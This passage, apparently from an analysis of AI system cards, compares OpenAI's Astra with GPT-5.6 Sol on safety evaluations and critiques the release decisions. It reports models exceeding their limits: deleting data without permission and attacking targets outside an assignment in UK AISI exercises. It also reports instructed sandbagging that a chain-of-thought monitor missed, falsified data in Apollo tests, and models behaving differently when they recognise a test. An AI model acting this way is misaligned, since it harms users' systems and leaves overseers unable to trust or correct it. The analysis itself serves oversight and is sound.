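| Severe misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Refusals of hacking requests disguised to get past safety training | 59% | 91.5% |
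| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tests, with users' default settings | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Runs with falsified data in a test by Apollo | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
| Coding simulations with signs that the model recognised a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success at controlling its own written reasoning, for reasoning of similar length | 16.1% | 60.9% |

For the coding simulation, OpenAI replayed its employees' real tasks with both models, and a monitor graded how the models behaved. A severe flag meant behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap as large as 73 to 34 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

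The true improvement could be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI had found that Astra's was less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe actions but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have taken severe actions equally often. A gap that large seems unlikely in ordinary coding, because nobody had told Astra to hide anything and many severe actions are obvious without the reasoning. But the card doesn't give the monitor's catch rates for these tasks.

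Even the lower rate would produce about 630 severe flags per million tasks. OpenAI cautions that the simulation used its own employees' work and does not directly measure safety for customers.

The resistance to disguised requests is also real but probably overstated. Attacking programs had developed the test prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. Four outside red-teaming companies then tested the model with its other safeguards switched on and found no attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious attack. The card doesn't report how often these teams succeed against a weak system.

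In the workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had 2.7 times as many misaligned outcomes as Astra with the default instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, and 5.5 times as many without them.

The most troubling outside result came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In simulated security exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 1.4%. The card has no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same exercises, so readers can't tell whether Astra improves on it.

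OpenAI's own test seems to contradict this, but it covered only two forbidden targets. OpenAI planted them in very difficult hacking tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI itself warns that a result of zero does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, and AISI found one that Astra did not respect when it used different scenarios.

The simulations may exaggerate the danger. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might not be real. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI was still investigating this at the time of release. It also noted that other developers' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before they attacked.

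Test recognition weakens the good results too. Apollo found signs of it in up to half of its samples. Because of this and its limited time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Reasoning that is harder to monitor also raises doubts about the other ratings. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this without being told to. But its conclusion that Astra is below the Critical level for biology and below the High level for AI self-improvement depends on the assumption that Astra was trying to do well on the tests.

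OpenAI listed the deterioration among the seven most important points in its *Safety overview* (2026). It justified releasing Astra anyway by arguing that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. It also extended its internal monitoring system to customers' use of the model with tools.

This argument is compensatory, since it lets better behaviour make up for weaker monitoring. That is reasonable if the evidence of better behaviour doesn't depend on the monitoring, but some of it does. The planted-target and workplace tests are more useful here because they measure what the model did. OpenAI promised not to accept further deterioration beyond a limit unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not publish the limit. The full safeguards report that informed the decision also stayed internal, partly because some details could help attackers.

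### Since Astra's release

OpenAI has revised the card several times. On 9 September it added warnings that an absence of failures proves little, and removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected some health scores after finding a configuration error, and published results from updated alignment tests. Astra again did not attack the planted targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 59.6% of cases.

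The model is also now used differently. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that only responds to questions, so the September results for coding and office work may not apply to dots.

The card's change log ends with that entry. It includes no results from AISI's follow-up experiments and no comparison between the simulated rate of severe flags and the rate among customers. OpenAI could make that comparison because it now monitors much of Astra's external use.

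### Uncertainty, access limits and the people affected

Anthropic strengthened safeguards for Opus 4 and OpenAI slowed work on Astra because they could not rule out that the models would help people who wanted to cause harm. Uncertainty about the models' own behaviour had much less effect. Anthropic released Opus 4 with part of Apollo's finding unexplained, and OpenAI released Astra while AISI was still trying to interpret its results. Anthropic's low confidence about automated research didn't change its rating for Mythos Preview either.

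The companies don't explain this difference, but a likely reason is that some risks are easier to guard against without delaying release. A developer can protect against weapons or hacking requests with classifiers and vetted access, and still sell the model. There is no equally easy precaution against a model that might deceive its users, so taking the doubt seriously would often mean delay. The prospect of a long delay does justify asking for stronger evidence of danger, but the companies should then state how much doubt they accepted.

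Anthropic and OpenAI released all three models with limits. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview and what they could use it for, then restricted what most people could do with Fable 5. OpenAI combined both methods for Astra. These limits kept many of the models' benefits and gave software maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers found them.

Access limits are much less effective against a model that exceeds its instructions. AISI's simulations involved a difficult security assignment but no malicious user, and vetted security professionals are the people most likely to give Astra such work. OpenAI relies on alignment training and monitoring to address this hazard, but acknowledges that the monitor can miss misaligned behaviour or intervene after harm has occurred.

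None of the three system cards has a chapter that assesses the effects of release on the people it could harm. Both Anthropic cards have a chapter on the model's own welfare, which runs to nearly 40 pages for Mythos Preview. In the EU, deployers are responsible for the fundamental rights assessment, so a developer may have no legal duty to write one. Developers of general-purpose models also can't know every use in advance.

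The cards contain parts of an impact assessment. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic describes large-scale harm as including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI considered three disasters: malware that spreads by itself, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. It also tested Astra's behaviour with users under 18 and measured how often the safeguards blocked legitimate security work.

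These passages cover severity and some groups of users, but they leave out most of the people who would suffer from an attack. A hospital with old software could lose its patient records to an attacker using one of these models, even if the hospital has never used one. Neither company estimates how many organisations are in that position or how likely an attack on them is, and neither says who would help them recover. Without this information, neither can justify any particular loss ratio.
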